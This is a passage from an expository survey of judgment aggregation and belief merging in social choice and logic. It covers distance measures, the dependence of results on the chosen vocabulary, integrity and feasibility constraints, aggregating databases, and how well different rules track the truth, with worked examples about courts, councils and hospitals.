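The tunnel example shows that linked issues can add weight to one side. Duddy and Piggins (2012), in *A measure of distance between judgment sets*, argue that the Hamming distance causes this problem. On the agenda p, q, p ∧ q, two members with judgments 111 and 100 are at distance 2. Both accept p, and given p, the formulas q and p ∧ q must be true or false together. So their only disagreement is about q, and the Hamming distance counts it twice.

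Duddy and Piggins base their alternative on the idea of a compromise. A judgment set lies *between* two others if it differs from both and agrees with at least one of them on every issue. They draw a graph in which each consistent judgment set is a point, and connect two points if no consistent set lies between them. The distance between two sets is the number of steps on the shortest path. No consistent set lies between 111 and 100, so their distance is 1. The set 000 lies between 100 and 010, so their distance is 2. The graph for this agenda is a square with the corners 111, 100, 000 and 010, and the new distance is the number of differences on p and q alone.

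Changing the questions or vocabulary can reverse a verdict. Suppose seven judges decide the contract case, where liability is defined as p ∧ q. Two judges accept p, q and liability (111), two accept only p (100), and three accept only q (010).

| Collective result | Total Hamming distance | Total Duddy–Piggins distance |
|---|---|---|
| 111 (liable) | 10 | **5** |
| 100 (not liable) | 10 | 8 |
| 010 (not liable) | **8** | 6 |
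| 000 (not liable) | 11 | 9 |

Duddy and Piggins prove that theirs is the only distance that meets five axioms. Three of these define a distance, and the fourth requires that if two sets have some compromise between them, at least one set lies exactly on the way from one to the other. The Hamming distance satisfies these four but not the fifth, which says that two different sets with nothing between them are at distance 1. The fifth axiom reflects the double-counting objection.

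The objection is strong if the verdict is only a consequence of the findings, as it is for a judge who applies the law. It is weaker if members have their own grounds for the compound issue. A doctor may be fairly sure that a patient has some infection without being sure which, so counting the doctor's answer on "some infection" separately gives weight to real evidence that the other answers don't capture. On p, q, p ∧ q, the new distance always gives the same result as premise-based voting, so it shares that rule's weakness and can find a defendant liable when most judges would not.

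### The agenda hidden in the atoms

Belief merging has no list of issues, but the Hamming distance depends on the choice of atoms, since it counts those on which two states differ. The contract case usually has three atoms, p, q and r, and minisum leaves three states tied. But r is not needed, because the law defines liability as p ∧ q. The judges' bases could contain only p and q, and the court could work out liability from the merged base. The court could also add an atom, such as "the defendant must pay damages", which is true exactly when the defendant is liable. The judges' opinions are the same in all three versions.

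| Atoms | Obligation and action | Obligation only | Action only | Neither | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, q | **2** | 3 | 3 | 4 | liable |
| p, q, r | **4** | **4** | **4** | 5 | tie |
| p, q, r, damages | 6 | **5** | **5** | 6 | not liable |

With two atoms, the defendant is liable. Each extra atom that depends on the verdict adds 1 to the distance between judge 1 and each of the other two judges, so the total for judge 1's state rises by 2 while the totals for the other judges' states rise by 1. Duddy and Piggins's distance would remove the effect here, because it gives all three versions the totals in the first row.

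The postulate IC3 does not prevent this, because it only requires an operator to ignore how the sources phrase their beliefs in a given vocabulary, and here the vocabulary itself changes. Marquis and Schwind make the same distinction between independence of syntax and independence of language in *Lost in Translation*. They call an operator language-independent if its results are preserved when its symbols are translated, and they apply the idea to both revision and merging.

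A court can reply that p and q are the natural atoms, since a judge hears evidence on each. Sometimes no vocabulary is more natural than the others. In 1991 the German parliament debated whether to move from Bonn to Berlin, and whether the government should move too. Another motion was that the two should not be separated, so "both in the same city" is as good a basic statement as "the parliament moves" or "the government moves". Each institution must be in one of the two cities, so the truth values of any two of these statements determine the third. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, imagine a committee of three. Member 1 wants both institutions to move, member 2 only the parliament and member 3 only the government.

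| Atoms | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament moves; government moves | yes, yes | yes, no | no, yes | yes, yes | both move |
| Parliament moves; same city | yes, yes | yes, no | no, no | yes, no | only the parliament moves |
| Government moves; same city | yes, yes | no, no | yes, no | yes, no | only the government moves |

Each vocabulary leads the committee to a different member's opinion. The table shows the results of premise-based voting with the two atoms as premises. Minisum merging gives the same results because no constraint prevents it from following the majority on each atom.

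This problem arises even with a single source. *Dalal's operator* revises a belief base by moving to the nearest states that fit the new information, measured by Hamming distance (the number of atoms that differ). *Model Transformations for Ranking Functions and Total Preorders* (2022) lists it as language-dependent. Suppose someone believes that both the parliament and the government will move, and then learns that the government will stay in Bonn. If the atoms are "the parliament moves" and "the government moves", the nearest state is the one where only the parliament moves. If the atoms are "the parliament moves" and "both are in the same city", the state where neither moves is equally near, so the person no longer knows whether the parliament will move.

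Cariani and colleagues ask which rules are *translation invariant*, meaning that their results do not depend on the vocabulary. They prove that a translation-invariant distance must give every pair of different states the same value, because a translation can turn any such pair into any other. Apart from the useless distance that is always zero, this leaves only the drastic distance, up to scale.

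A disadvantage of the drastic distance is that it ignores near-agreement between sources. Suppose that, of five sources judging five atoms, two hold 00000 and the others hold 11100, 11110 and 11111. The last three all accept the first three atoms, and minisum with the Hamming distance selects 11100. With the drastic distance, 00000 wins because two sources hold exactly that state and every other state has at most one.

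Invariance is more restrictive if the group must also return a single complete opinion. When there are at least two more possible states than members, Cariani and colleagues show that an invariant rule must adopt one of the members' opinions, and can base that choice only on which members hold identical opinions. If all the members disagree, the rule has to favour a particular member, so it is not anonymous. Allowing ties solves this, because the rule can then select every state that the largest number of members accept. For the Bonn committee, this means returning all three members' opinions, which reflects their disagreement but leaves the decision open.

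### Who may set the questions

Cariani and colleagues recommend translation invariance for groups that cannot settle on a way of framing their problem, and treat it as one desirable property among several. The same reasoning applies to the agenda. A fixed agenda is useful if somebody has the authority to set it. In the contract case, the law determines which findings matter before the case begins and before anyone knows what the judges will think, so both parties can prepare their arguments on the points the court will decide. A party could challenge dropping r from the agenda or adding a fourth issue as a change to the procedure.

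Authority to set the agenda is not enough. The chair of the central bank had that authority, but also wanted a particular answer and knew how the members would vote. An agenda is less likely to be manipulated if the person who sets it has no stake in the result, or if the group fixes it before anyone's opinion is known. Letting members add questions also helps, since any board member could then have exposed the contradiction by putting "prices will rise" back on the agenda.

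A fixed agenda works poorly when nobody knows in advance which questions are relevant, as with the hospital units and the link between warfarin and blood tests. Merging does not require anyone to think of the question beforehand. It shifts influence from the chair to the sources, since any source can introduce a topic by recording a belief about it. Everaere and colleagues warn that changing a single base can strongly affect the result.

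If the questions are known but contested, as in the Bonn debate, merging with the Hamming distance only moves the dispute from the issues to the atoms, where it may be harder to notice. Members of a committee can read its agenda and object to it. A database designer, however, may have chosen the atoms years earlier for storage reasons, without considering that they would give the verdict in a case two votes instead of one. A designer who cannot justify one vocabulary over another can run the merge with each plausible set of atoms. If the results agree, the choice does no harm. If they differ, the sources' beliefs do not settle the question, and the group needs either an agreed vocabulary or a method whose result does not depend on the vocabulary, such as the drastic distance.

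## What the constraints stand for and whom they bind

Anyone who sets up a collective decision has to specify which results the group may not return. Both belief merging and judgment aggregation can do this with constraints. Belief merging uses the integrity constraint μ. The standard form of judgment aggregation has no such formula, but *The problem of constrained judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2009) adds constraints explicitly and gives the law on breach of contract and a limited budget as examples.

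Judgment aggregation applies the constraint to both the individual judgments and the result, so in a court that uses it, no judge may submit 110 and the court may not return it. A merging operator applies the constraint μ only to the result. Endriss (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation with Rationality and Feasibility Constraints*, observes that belief merging usually requires only that each source obey the laws of logic. Whether this requirement is too lax depends on what the constraint stands for.

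### Rules of reasoning, physical laws and limits

| What the constraint is | Example | May a member's input violate it? |
|---|---|---|
| A rule of reasoning | The defendant is liable if and only if there was an obligation and a breach | No. A judge who violates it has made a mistake, and the court can ask for a new judgment |
| A physical law, or a fact about what words mean | If Lyon is north of Aix and Aix is north of Marseille, Lyon is north of Marseille | Not knowingly. But a source may fail to mention the law, and then its base leaves impossible states open |
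| A limit on the outcome | The town can pay for only two of three projects | Yes. A councillor can think that all three are worth having |

The same formula can express different kinds of constraint. For example, ¬(a ∧ b ∧ c) could mean that a town cannot afford all three projects or that three switches can never be closed together. It also matters whether members submit beliefs or wishes, because it is a mistake to believe that all three switches are closed but not to wish that they were.

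Members may also disagree about how the premises bear on the conclusion, as in a model by Michael Miller that Endriss mentions. Such a group cannot treat the link between premises and conclusion as a constraint and has to vote on it like any other issue.

### Which rules pass a constraint on to the group

*Binary Aggregation with Integrity Constraints* (Grandi and Endriss, 2011) provides a simple setting for studying whether a group obeys a constraint when all its members do. Each issue is an atom, each member answers yes or no to every issue, and a separate formula specifies which combinations of answers are rational. For example, the agenda p, q, p ∧ q becomes three atoms p, q and r with the constraint (p ∧ q) ↔ r. A rule *lifts* a constraint if the group's answers satisfy it whenever every member's answers do.

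Grandi and Endriss, in *Lifting Integrity Constraints in Binary Aggregation*, imagine a university committee voting on a new building (U), a sports centre (S) and more catering (C). The building and the sports centre together would overload the present canteens, so the constraint is (U ∧ S) → C. One member wants only the sports centre, another only the building, and the third wants all three. Each member's vote satisfies the constraint, but the majority approves the building and the sports centre and rejects the catering. Majority voting therefore does not "lift" this constraint, since the collective decision can violate it even when every member's vote satisfies it.

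Suppose the building alone would overload the canteens, so that the constraint is U → C. If every member obeys this constraint, the majority outcome does too, because a majority for U and a majority against C would share at least one member, and that member would violate the constraint.

The difference is in how many terms each constraint has when written as a *clause*, which joins atoms or negated atoms with "or". U → C becomes ¬U ∨ C, with two terms, and (U ∧ S) → C becomes ¬U ∨ ¬S ∨ C, with three. Grandi and Endriss prove that majority voting lifts a constraint if and only if the constraint is equivalent to a set of clauses with at most two terms each. This is the test for safe agendas in another form, since a three-term clause forbids one combination of three answers.

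Grandi (2012), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, finds three-term clauses in other voting paradoxes too. Suppose three voters rank three candidates in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the group has no ranking. This violates the constraint "if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C", which has three terms.

Quotas that guarantee one constraint can fail to guarantee another. Suppose each of five councillors must support at least one of three projects, and the town must adopt at least one. Majority voting can leave the town with none, if the projects get two, two and one votes. A quota of two votes per project guarantees at least one, because three failed projects would have at most three votes between them and the councillors cast at least five. Suppose also that no councillor may support all three projects and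 the town may not adopt all three. The councillors can then cast at most ten votes, so the three quotas must add up to more than ten to rule out adopting all three. They must add up to less than eight to guarantee at least one project, so no quotas between one and five votes do both.

A rule defined without reference to the constraint lifts every constraint if and only if it always adopts some member's whole set of answers. Rules with focal protection against agenda manipulation do this, as does the rule that picks the member whose answers are closest on average to everybody else's.

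### Members who may ignore the budget

Lifting assumes that the members and the group obey the same constraint. Endriss drops this assumption and uses two formulas, a *rationality constraint* that binds the members and a *feasibility constraint* that binds the result. In his example, five councillors vote on refurbishing a school, holding a summer festival and building a car park. Every councillor wants to please somebody, so supporting nothing would be irrational. The town cannot afford all three projects, but the councillors may judge each on its merits without considering the budget.

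| | School | Festival | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Councillor 2 | no | no | yes |
| Councillor 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Councillor 4 | yes | yes | no |
| Councillor 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

The majority result exceeds the budget, as does councillor 5's own vote, which is legitimate. Among the affordable results, the school with the festival and the school with the car park each agree with nine of the fifteen votes, more than any other. Endriss suggests that a tie-break might favour the car park, since the festival would leave councillor 2 on the losing side of every vote. Gmax also selects the school with the car park.

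Majority voting guarantees a feasible result only under two conditions, which Endriss proves are also sufficient. One is that the members' constraint entails the group's. Otherwise, all the members could submit the same infeasible set of answers, and the majority result would be that set. Majority voting can therefore break any budget that members are free to ignore, even one as simple as "not both", which the result would satisfy if every member's answers did.

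The other condition is that any clause in the group's constraint that cannot be shortened to two terms must follow from a clause of at most two terms that binds the members. Suppose a council must fund at least one of a museum, a school and a tram line. If each councillor has to support at least one of the three, majority votes may reject all three. If each has to support the museum or the school, an odd-sized council will always fund at least one of those two, which satisfies the group's constraint.

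The members' constraint can also be stricter than the group's. Endriss suggests that it may be irrational for one person to support both subsidies for health education and tax breaks for fast-food chains, although a group might accept both as a compromise.

The feasibility constraint can decide who wins an election. Suppose three members of a hiring committee rank the candidates A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Each ranking is a set of yes/no answers about pairs, so three members put A above B, three put A above C, and all five put B above C. The committee looks for the result that agrees with as many of these answers as possible.

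| The result must be | Best result | Agreements | Runner-up | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a full ranking | A, B, C | 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 | B, A, C | 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 |
| one winner, with the others tied | B | 2 + 5 = 7 | A | 3 + 3 = 6 |

With the same votes and the same principle of aggregation, candidate A comes first if the committee has to produce a ranking, but B gets the job if it only has to name a winner. Endriss proves that the full-ranking version is always the Kemeny voting rule and the single-winner version is always the Borda rule, which gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

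### Constraints on whole databases

Real databases contain tables, not lists of yes/no answers. Belardinelli and Grandi (2018), in *Database Aggregation*, extend lifting to them. Every source submits a complete database, and a quota rule keeps a row if enough sources have it. The union of the databases has a quota of one, and their intersection requires all the sources. Belardinelli and Grandi work out which quota rules lift three constraints that database designers use every day:

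- *Functional dependency*: one entry determines another, so a patient has only one responsible doctor. A quota rule lifts this if and only if the quota is more than half the sources.
- *Value constraint*: an entry must come from an approved list, such as the list of blood groups. Any rule that never invents a row lifts it, provided the sources share the same list.
- *Referential constraint*: an entry in one table must also appear in another, so every patient on the ward list has a row in the table of responsible doctors. A quota rule lifts this if and only if a single source is enough to put a row in that second table.

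Suppose three hospital units all list patient 17 on the ward, but each names a different responsible doctor. Majority voting keeps the patient and drops all three doctors, which violates the referential constraint. A quota of one for the doctors' table keeps all three doctors, which violates the functional dependency. Lifting the referential constraint requires a quota of one for that table, while lifting the functional dependency requires a quota of more than half the sources. With two or more sources, one vote is never more than half, so no quota rule lifts both constraints. Yet a table that other tables refer to normally has such a dependency, because its purpose is lookup.

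The hospital can adopt one unit's whole database, which satisfies every constraint that all the units satisfy. Or it can choose, from all the databases that satisfy the constraints, one with the smallest total distance to the three units' databases. Here that means keeping the patient and any one of the doctors. Each choice of doctor gives a total of four differing rows, compared with six if the hospital deletes the patient.

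The majority database also gives odd answers. All three units would say that patient 17 has a doctor, but the majority database contains no doctor for the patient. Belardinelli and Grandi show that, under the union, combining the databases gives the same result as combining the answers, as long as the query uses only "or" and "there is". A query with "and" can link a row from one unit to a row from another, which is how the hospital found out about the blood tests. Combining the units' separate answers would have missed the connection.

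### Wishes that the constraint makes impossible

Belief merging also takes into account wishes that the group cannot grant. One of the four flat owners, owner 4, wants a tennis court and a car park without a higher rent, so no model of owner 4's base satisfies μ. The merging operator still measures how far each possible decision is from what owner 4 wants.

This affects the outcome. Without owner 4, Gmax leaves the pool alone, the tennis court alone and the car park alone tied, each at distances 2, 2 and 1 from the other owners. The pool alone is at distance 2 from owner 4's wishes, and the tennis court or the car park alone is at distance 1, so owner 4's vote eliminates the pool. That seems right, because owner 4 has made no mistake about the rent and has told the meeting something useful about which facilities to prefer. If the meeting accepted only wishes that satisfy μ, owner 4 would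 have to decide which part to give up before knowing what the others wanted.

### Beliefs that the constraint makes impossible

The case for counting such inputs is weaker when the bases contain beliefs and μ is a physical law. Schwind, Konieczny and Marquis, in *Belief base rationalization for propositional merging*, argue that the group should then correct each base before merging them.

In their example, Alice believes that Lyon is north of Aix-en-Provence and Aix is north of Marseille. Bob believes that Aix is the southernmost of the three. The atoms are "Lyon is north of Aix", "Aix is north of Marseille" and "Lyon is north of Marseille", in that order. Alice's base has the models 110 and 111, and Bob's has 100 and 101. But 110 is impossible, because it puts Lyon north of Aix, Aix north of Marseille and Marseille north of Lyon. The constraint μ excludes both 110 and 001, so correcting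 Alice's base leaves only 111.

| Order from north to south | State | Alice as stated | Alice corrected | Bob | Sum as stated | Sum corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon, Aix, Marseille | 111 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** | **1** |
| Lyon, Marseille, Aix | 101 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | **1** |
| Marseille, Lyon, Aix | 100 | 1 | 2 | 0 | **1** | 2 |
| Aix, Lyon, Marseille | 011 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Aix, Marseille, Lyon | 010 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
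| Marseille, Aix, Lyon | 000 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Without the correction, the group concludes only that Lyon is north of Aix. The north-to-south order Marseille, Lyon, Aix remains possible because it is one step from 110, which describes an impossible map. With the correction, the group also concludes that Lyon is north of Marseille.

In their other example, Bob believes that Charles lives in Rijsel and mentions that Rijsel is the Flemish name for Lille. Alice believes that Charles does not live in Lille, without mentioning the other name. With separate atoms for "lives in Lille" and "lives in Rijsel", Alice's base allows the impossible state 01, where Charles lives in Rijsel but not in Lille. The state 11 fits Bob's base exactly and is one step from 01, so its total is 1. The state 00 fits Alice's base but is two steps from Bob's, so its total is 2. Minisum concludes that Charles lives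 in Lille, only because Bob added a remark about names. If the group corrects Alice's base to 00, both states have a total of 2 and the question stays open, as it should when two people disagree.

The map is a harder case than Schwind and colleagues allow. They defend the extra conclusion by arguing that it follows from Alice's beliefs and does not conflict with Bob's. But it follows only through her claim that Aix is north of Marseille, which Bob denies. If Bob is right about that, Alice has given no reason to put Lyon north of Marseille. The correction is justified if she has the whole map in mind and would have put Lyon there if asked. If she only reported two beliefs, it credits her with a third that she may not have formed.

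Correcting a base to fit μ suits beliefs about the world much better than wishes. The simplest correction is to add μ to the base, but a base that contradicts μ then contributes nothing. For the flat owners, this would silence owner 4 and bring the pool back into the tie. A gentler method replaces such a base with the states nearest to it that satisfy μ. Owner 4 would then count as equally content with the tennis court alone and with all three facilities at a higher rent, which is not what owner 4 asked for.

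### Tightening a constraint

Correction also has a formal cost. Schwind and colleagues prove that both methods preserve the postulates IC0 to IC6 but can break IC7 and IC8, which govern what happens when a group that has merged under μ₁ learns of a further constraint μ₂:

- IC7: Δ(E, μ₁) ∧ μ₂ entails Δ(E, μ₁ ∧ μ₂). Every selected state that satisfies the new constraint stays selected.
- IC8: if Δ(E, μ₁) ∧ μ₂ is consistent, then Δ(E, μ₁ ∧ μ₂) entails Δ(E, μ₁). If any selected state survives, no state from outside the selection may join it.

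Under Gmax, the flat owners had selected two possible decisions, the tennis court alone or the car park alone. If the city then refuses permission for a tennis court, IC7 requires the car park alone to remain selected and IC8 rules out selecting any other decision alongside it, so the owners build the car park. If the city refuses the car park as well, neither selected decision is possible and neither postulate determines the result. The owners then take the next possible decision in their ranking, the pool alone.

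Correction breaks this pattern because a new constraint changes the bases as well as the list of candidates. Schwind and colleagues prove this with formulas that could describe a water pipe with a main valve (a) and a bypass valve (b). One sensor reports that the main valve is closed, another that it is open, and neither measures the bypass. With no constraint, all four states have a total distance of 1, so all four are selected. Then an engineer sees water flowing, so at least one valve is open (a ∨ b). IC7 requires the three remaining states to stay selected.

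If the group corrects the bases, the sensor that reported a closed main valve is treated as also reporting an open bypass, and its only model is 01. The states 11 and 01 then have a total of 1, while 10, where only the main valve is open, has a total of 2 and is excluded. The group concludes that the bypass is open, although no instrument has measured it. Here the postulate gives the better answer, since each of the three states requires exactly one faulty reading.

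IC8 fails in a similar way if the second sensor also reports that the bypass is closed. Before anyone sees the water, the group selects 10 and 00, so it accepts that the bypass is closed. Flowing water rules out 00, and IC8 then requires the group to select 10 alone. After correction, however, the sensors' models are 01 and 10, every possible state has a total of 2, and the group no longer has a view on the bypass. Following the postulate again gives a better result, because the extra reading is evidence, unlike Bob's remark about Rijsel, and 10 requires one faulty reading while the other possible states require two.

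Schwind and colleagues prove that only the sum with the drastic distance avoids the conflict, satisfying all the postulates and giving the same result whether or not the group adds μ to the bases first. With this distance, an impossible state does not count in favour of the states near it. But, as with changes of vocabulary, the drawback is that near-agreement counts for nothing. Owner 4 would have no influence, since no possible decision gives owner 4 everything they want.

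A designer who wants to keep near-agreement can split μ into facts and limits. Suppose a hospital's records use both "warfarin" and the brand name Coumadin. The hospital can use the fact that these are the same drug to correct every unit's records before merging. A rule that the pharmacy will supply only certain drugs is a limit, and applies only to the result. The corrected records change only if the facts do, so the hospital can tighten the pharmacy's rule without violating IC7 or IC8.

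## Which method is more likely to find the truth

No fact determines whether the flat owners should build a swimming pool or a tennis court, so they could only ask for a fair method. The hospital units, however, can get the answer wrong, because the patient either is allergic to penicillin or is not. How much fairness should count against accuracy depends on the problem, as *The Joint Aggregation of Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* also suggests. Many decisions involve both facts and preferences. For example, a town choosing between projects has to estimate what each would cost and then decide which ones it wants.

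### Why larger groups can be more accurate

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about majority votes on a single yes/no question. If every member of a group is right with the same probability, above one half, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability approaching 1. For example, if each judge is right with probability 0.7, a majority vote among three judges is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, and among eleven with probability 0.92. If each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right.

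Dietrich and List extend this to several issues with many possible values. They start from a contest at an English fair, where around 800 people guessed the weight of an ox and the statistician Francis Galton collected the guesses. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight 1,198. Their Theorem 4 gives conditions under which the median becomes more accurate on every issue as the group grows, with a probability of being exactly right that approaches 1:

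- *Independence*: once the true values are fixed, one member's errors say nothing about another's.
- *Homogeneity*: all members have the same probability of giving each answer.
- *Competence*: whatever the true values are, each member has a probability above one half of not underestimating any given one, and also a probability above one half of not overestimating it.

A competent member can still be wrong most of the time. Someone who guesses too low 45% of the time, too high 45% of the time and exactly right 10% of the time meets the condition, because their guess is at or below the true value 55% of the time and at or above it 55% of the time. The condition requires some chance of an exact guess, so the theorem suits values that people round, such as amounts in whole pounds.

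Under these conditions the doctrinal paradox becomes unlikely in large groups, because the majority is almost certain to be right on every issue and true judgments are consistent with one another. The contract case shows that the conditions are demanding. Suppose both premises are true, and each judge has a 0.7 probability of being right about the obligation and, independently, a 0.7 probability of being right about the action. Each judge is then right about liability with probability only 0.49. The paradox becomes more likely as the court grows, because majorities become almost certain to accept both premises and reject liability.

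Dietrich and List call the assumptions of Theorem 4 "very unrealistic". Homogeneity matters least, since the probability still approaches 1 if members are competent on average. Independence fails whenever members talk to each other or rely on the same evidence, and competence fails whenever that evidence misleads them. Their Theorem 5 therefore counts these shared influences as part of the situation. Members need only *tend* to be competent, meaning that situations where they have, say, a 0.7 probability of being right are at least as common as situations where they have a 0.3 probability.

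Suppose the documents in a case are genuine with probability 0.8 and forged with probability 0.2. Each judge is right with probability 0.7 if the documents are genuine and 0.3 if they are forged. A single judge is right with probability 0.62, the majority in a court of three with probability 0.67, and the majority in a court of eleven with probability 0.75. A court of any size stays below 0.8, because a large court that relies on forged documents is almost certainly wrong.

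A majority is also the wrong threshold when members lean toward one answer. If many smoke detectors each sound with probability 0.4 when there is a fire and 0.1 when there is none, most will stay silent during a fire, so a majority rule would miss nearly all fires. A quota of one quarter would catch nearly all fires with hardly any false alarms. Dietrich and List note that jury theorems extend to rules of this kind if the threshold offsets the lean.

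### Voting on the reasons or on the verdict

Most work on accuracy in judgment aggregation compares the premise-based rule with the conclusion-based rule. The table gives the probability that a court of three independent judges reaches the right verdict when each judge is right on each premise with probability 0.7.

| What is true | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation and action (liable) | **0.615** | 0.485 |
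| Only one of them (not liable) | 0.831 | **0.886** |
| Neither (not liable) | 0.953 | **0.977** |
| Average, if the four states are equally likely | 0.807 | 0.809 |

When both premises are true, the premise-based court reaches the right verdict only if it gets both premises right, which happens with probability 0.784² = 0.615. Under the conclusion-based rule, each judge votes for liability with probability 0.49, and at least two of the three do so with probability 0.485. When only one premise is true, the premise-based court wrongly finds liability if it accepts both, which happens with probability 0.784 × 0.216 = 0.169.

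The conclusion-based rule does better in the lower rows because it leans towards "not liable". A judge has to accept two separate claims before voting for liability, so mistakes mostly lead to votes for "not liable". A court that cleared everybody without hearing any evidence would be right in the same two rows every time and would average 0.75, so the averages of about 0.81 are less impressive than they look.

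Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, used Condorcet's theorem to compare the two rules in general. The premise-based rule is always better at reaching the right verdict for the right reasons. If only the verdict matters, it is still mostly better, but the conclusion-based rule is more reliable in some cases. In the example, the premise-based court has a 0.615 probability of judging both premises correctly, whichever of them are true. When only one premise is true, it also has a 0.216 probability of reaching the right verdict from wrong findings.

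Wrong findings matter more in some decisions than in others. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, describe a city council that should build a harbour only if there is enough demand and the nearby marine reserve would not suffer. If the council refuses because it wrongly finds too little demand, but the reserve would have suffered, the refusal is still right and little harm is done. But a job applicant turned down for a false reason can contest the decision, and a court may have to reopen a case if its grounds were mistaken.

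Hartmann and Sprenger also thought Bovens and Rabinowicz had compared the premise-based rule with too weak an alternative. One of the rules Bovens and Rabinowicz considered returned a complete judgment set only if more than half the members held it, and they counted every other case as an error. Hartmann and Sprenger replaced it with a plurality rule, which adopts the judgment set that the most members hold and breaks ties by a fixed order of members. In the three-judge example, the plurality rule gets both premises right with probability 0.565, compared with 0.615 for the premise-based rule.

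They prove that, for any group size and any individual accuracy above one half, the premise-based rule is the best of all *unbiased* rules at identifying the true state, meaning which premises are true. Roughly, a rule is unbiased if it treats yes and no alike on each premise. If every state is equally likely beforehand, the most probable state given the votes is the one that matches the majority on each premise, so no rule can do better on average. Since an unbiased rule is equally accurate in every state, the result holds for any other prior probabilities. A biased rule can still be more accurate in particular states. For example, a court that always answers no is never wrong when both premises are false.

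Hartmann and Sprenger found in numerical tests that the plurality rule is often only marginally less reliable. It also never commits a group to a set of judgments that nobody holds. It may suit a public body better too, because a council can vote on complete draft motions more easily than it can split one motion into parts and then infer the decision.

Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, calculated how accurate members must be on each of two premises for a very large group to recognise a true conclusion. By this measure, merging falls between the two voting rules if the court treats liability as a third atomic proposition.

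| Method | Accuracy needed on each premise | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | above 0.5 | p > 1/2 |
| Minisum, with liability as an atom | above 0.618 | p + p² > 1 |
| Conclusion-based | above 0.707 | p² > 1/2 |

In this table, p is a member's accuracy. The middle condition comes from comparing 111 with 010. Minisum ranks 111 above 010 if the yes votes on obligation and liability together outnumber the no votes. In a large group the shares of yes votes are p and p², so p + p² must exceed 1. Adding an atom for damages that repeats the verdict would raise the required accuracy to 0.651. If the conclusion is false, all three methods reject it in a large enough group whenever members are better than chance.

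In small groups of weak judges, the conclusion-based rule can do better than the premise-based rule. With three judges who are each right with probability 0.56, and four equally likely states, the premise-based court reaches the right verdict with probability 0.67 and the conclusion-based court with 0.71. A court this small often has majorities for both premises by chance. Clearing everyone would beat both rules, so the result reflects the judges' weakness more than the merits of either rule.

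Hartmann and colleagues also tested cases where wrongly accepting the conclusion is much worse than wrongly rejecting it. With eleven members and an accuracy of 0.7, the premise-based rule still had the highest expected value. Most of this research assumes that all members are equally accurate. *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments* reports that de Clippel and Eliaz allowed accuracy to vary and also found the premise-based rule better most of the time.

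### Merging as a statistical estimate

Merging by distance looks like a way of keeping everybody reasonably content, but it can also be a method of estimation. Suppose n sources each report on m atoms, and each source errs on each atom independently with the same probability e, below one half. If the true state is ω, the probability that a source reports a state at Hamming distance d from ω is

eᵈ × (1 − e)ᵐ⁻ᵈ = (1 − e)ᵐ × (e / (1 − e))ᵈ

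Multiplying over all n sources gives

(1 − e)ᵐⁿ × (e / (1 − e))ᴰ

where D is the sum of the distances. Since e / (1 − e) is less than 1, the reports are most probable if ω is the state with the smallest total distance, and that is the minisum state. If μ rules out some states, the same comparison applies to those that remain. A source that does not measure some atom adds no factor for it, so the argument also covers sensors that report on only some of the atoms.

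When the aim is accuracy, the atoms of the vocabulary should be the propositions on which sources err independently. A judge who derives liability from the two premises makes no separate error about it, so liability should not be an atom. With only the premises p and q as atoms, minisum selects 11 (both true) for the three judges in the contract case, as the premise-based rule does.

But the most likely state need not give the most likely verdict. If e is 0.3 and all four states were equally likely beforehand, the most likely state is the one in which both majority findings are true, and it gives the verdict "liable". Its probability is only 0.7² = 0.49, so "not liable" is slightly more probable, at 0.51.

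Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis study this approach for belief bases in general in *Belief Merging Operators as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*. A *noise model* specifies how probable each possible profile is, given the true state. An operator is a *maximum likelihood estimator* for that noise if it always returns exactly the states that make the observed profile most probable. If the sources err independently and in the same way, such an operator satisfies every IC postulate except possibly IC2 (no change without conflict) and IC4 (fairness). This result supports the postulates on different grounds from the usual appeal to rationality.

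They also argue that the sum, the sum of squares and Gmax are each the right estimator for some kind of noise, whatever distance is used. This is a weak recommendation on its own, because a designer still has to know what kind of noise the sources have.

| How the sources err | Operator that finds the most likely state |
|---|---|
| On each atom separately, with the same probability below one half | Sum of Hamming distances (minisum) |
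| On each state separately, wrongly keeping or excluding it with the same probability below one half | Sum with the drastic distance |
| With a probability that falls very steeply as the report gets further from the truth | Sum of squares, or Gmax in the extreme case |

The second row would suit detectives who check each suspect separately, since their errors about different suspects are independent. The best guess is then whichever suspect appears on the most lists. The third row gives a reason to use arbitration for purely factual questions. Suppose a report at distance d from the truth has a probability proportional to 2 to the power −d², and three sources report 00, 11 and 11. If the truth is 11, one source has made an error of size 2, and the probability of the three reports is proportional to 1/16. If the truth is 01, all three have made errors of size 1, and the probability is proportional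 to 1/8. The compromise 01 is therefore more likely than 11, although no source reported it.

Everaere and colleagues propose another model for noisy sensors, called *atom swap noise*, in which each state enters a base independently, with a probability that shrinks as its Hamming distance from the truth grows. They state that minisum is the right estimator for it, but their proof counts only the nearest model of each base. If a single source reports a ∨ b, whose models are 11, 10 and 01, minisum leaves all three tied. Under atom swap noise, 11 is the most likely, because it is one atom away from each of the other two, whereas 10 and 01 are two atoms apart. The result is more reliable in the simple case where each source reports a value or nothing for each atom, and errors on each atom are independent.

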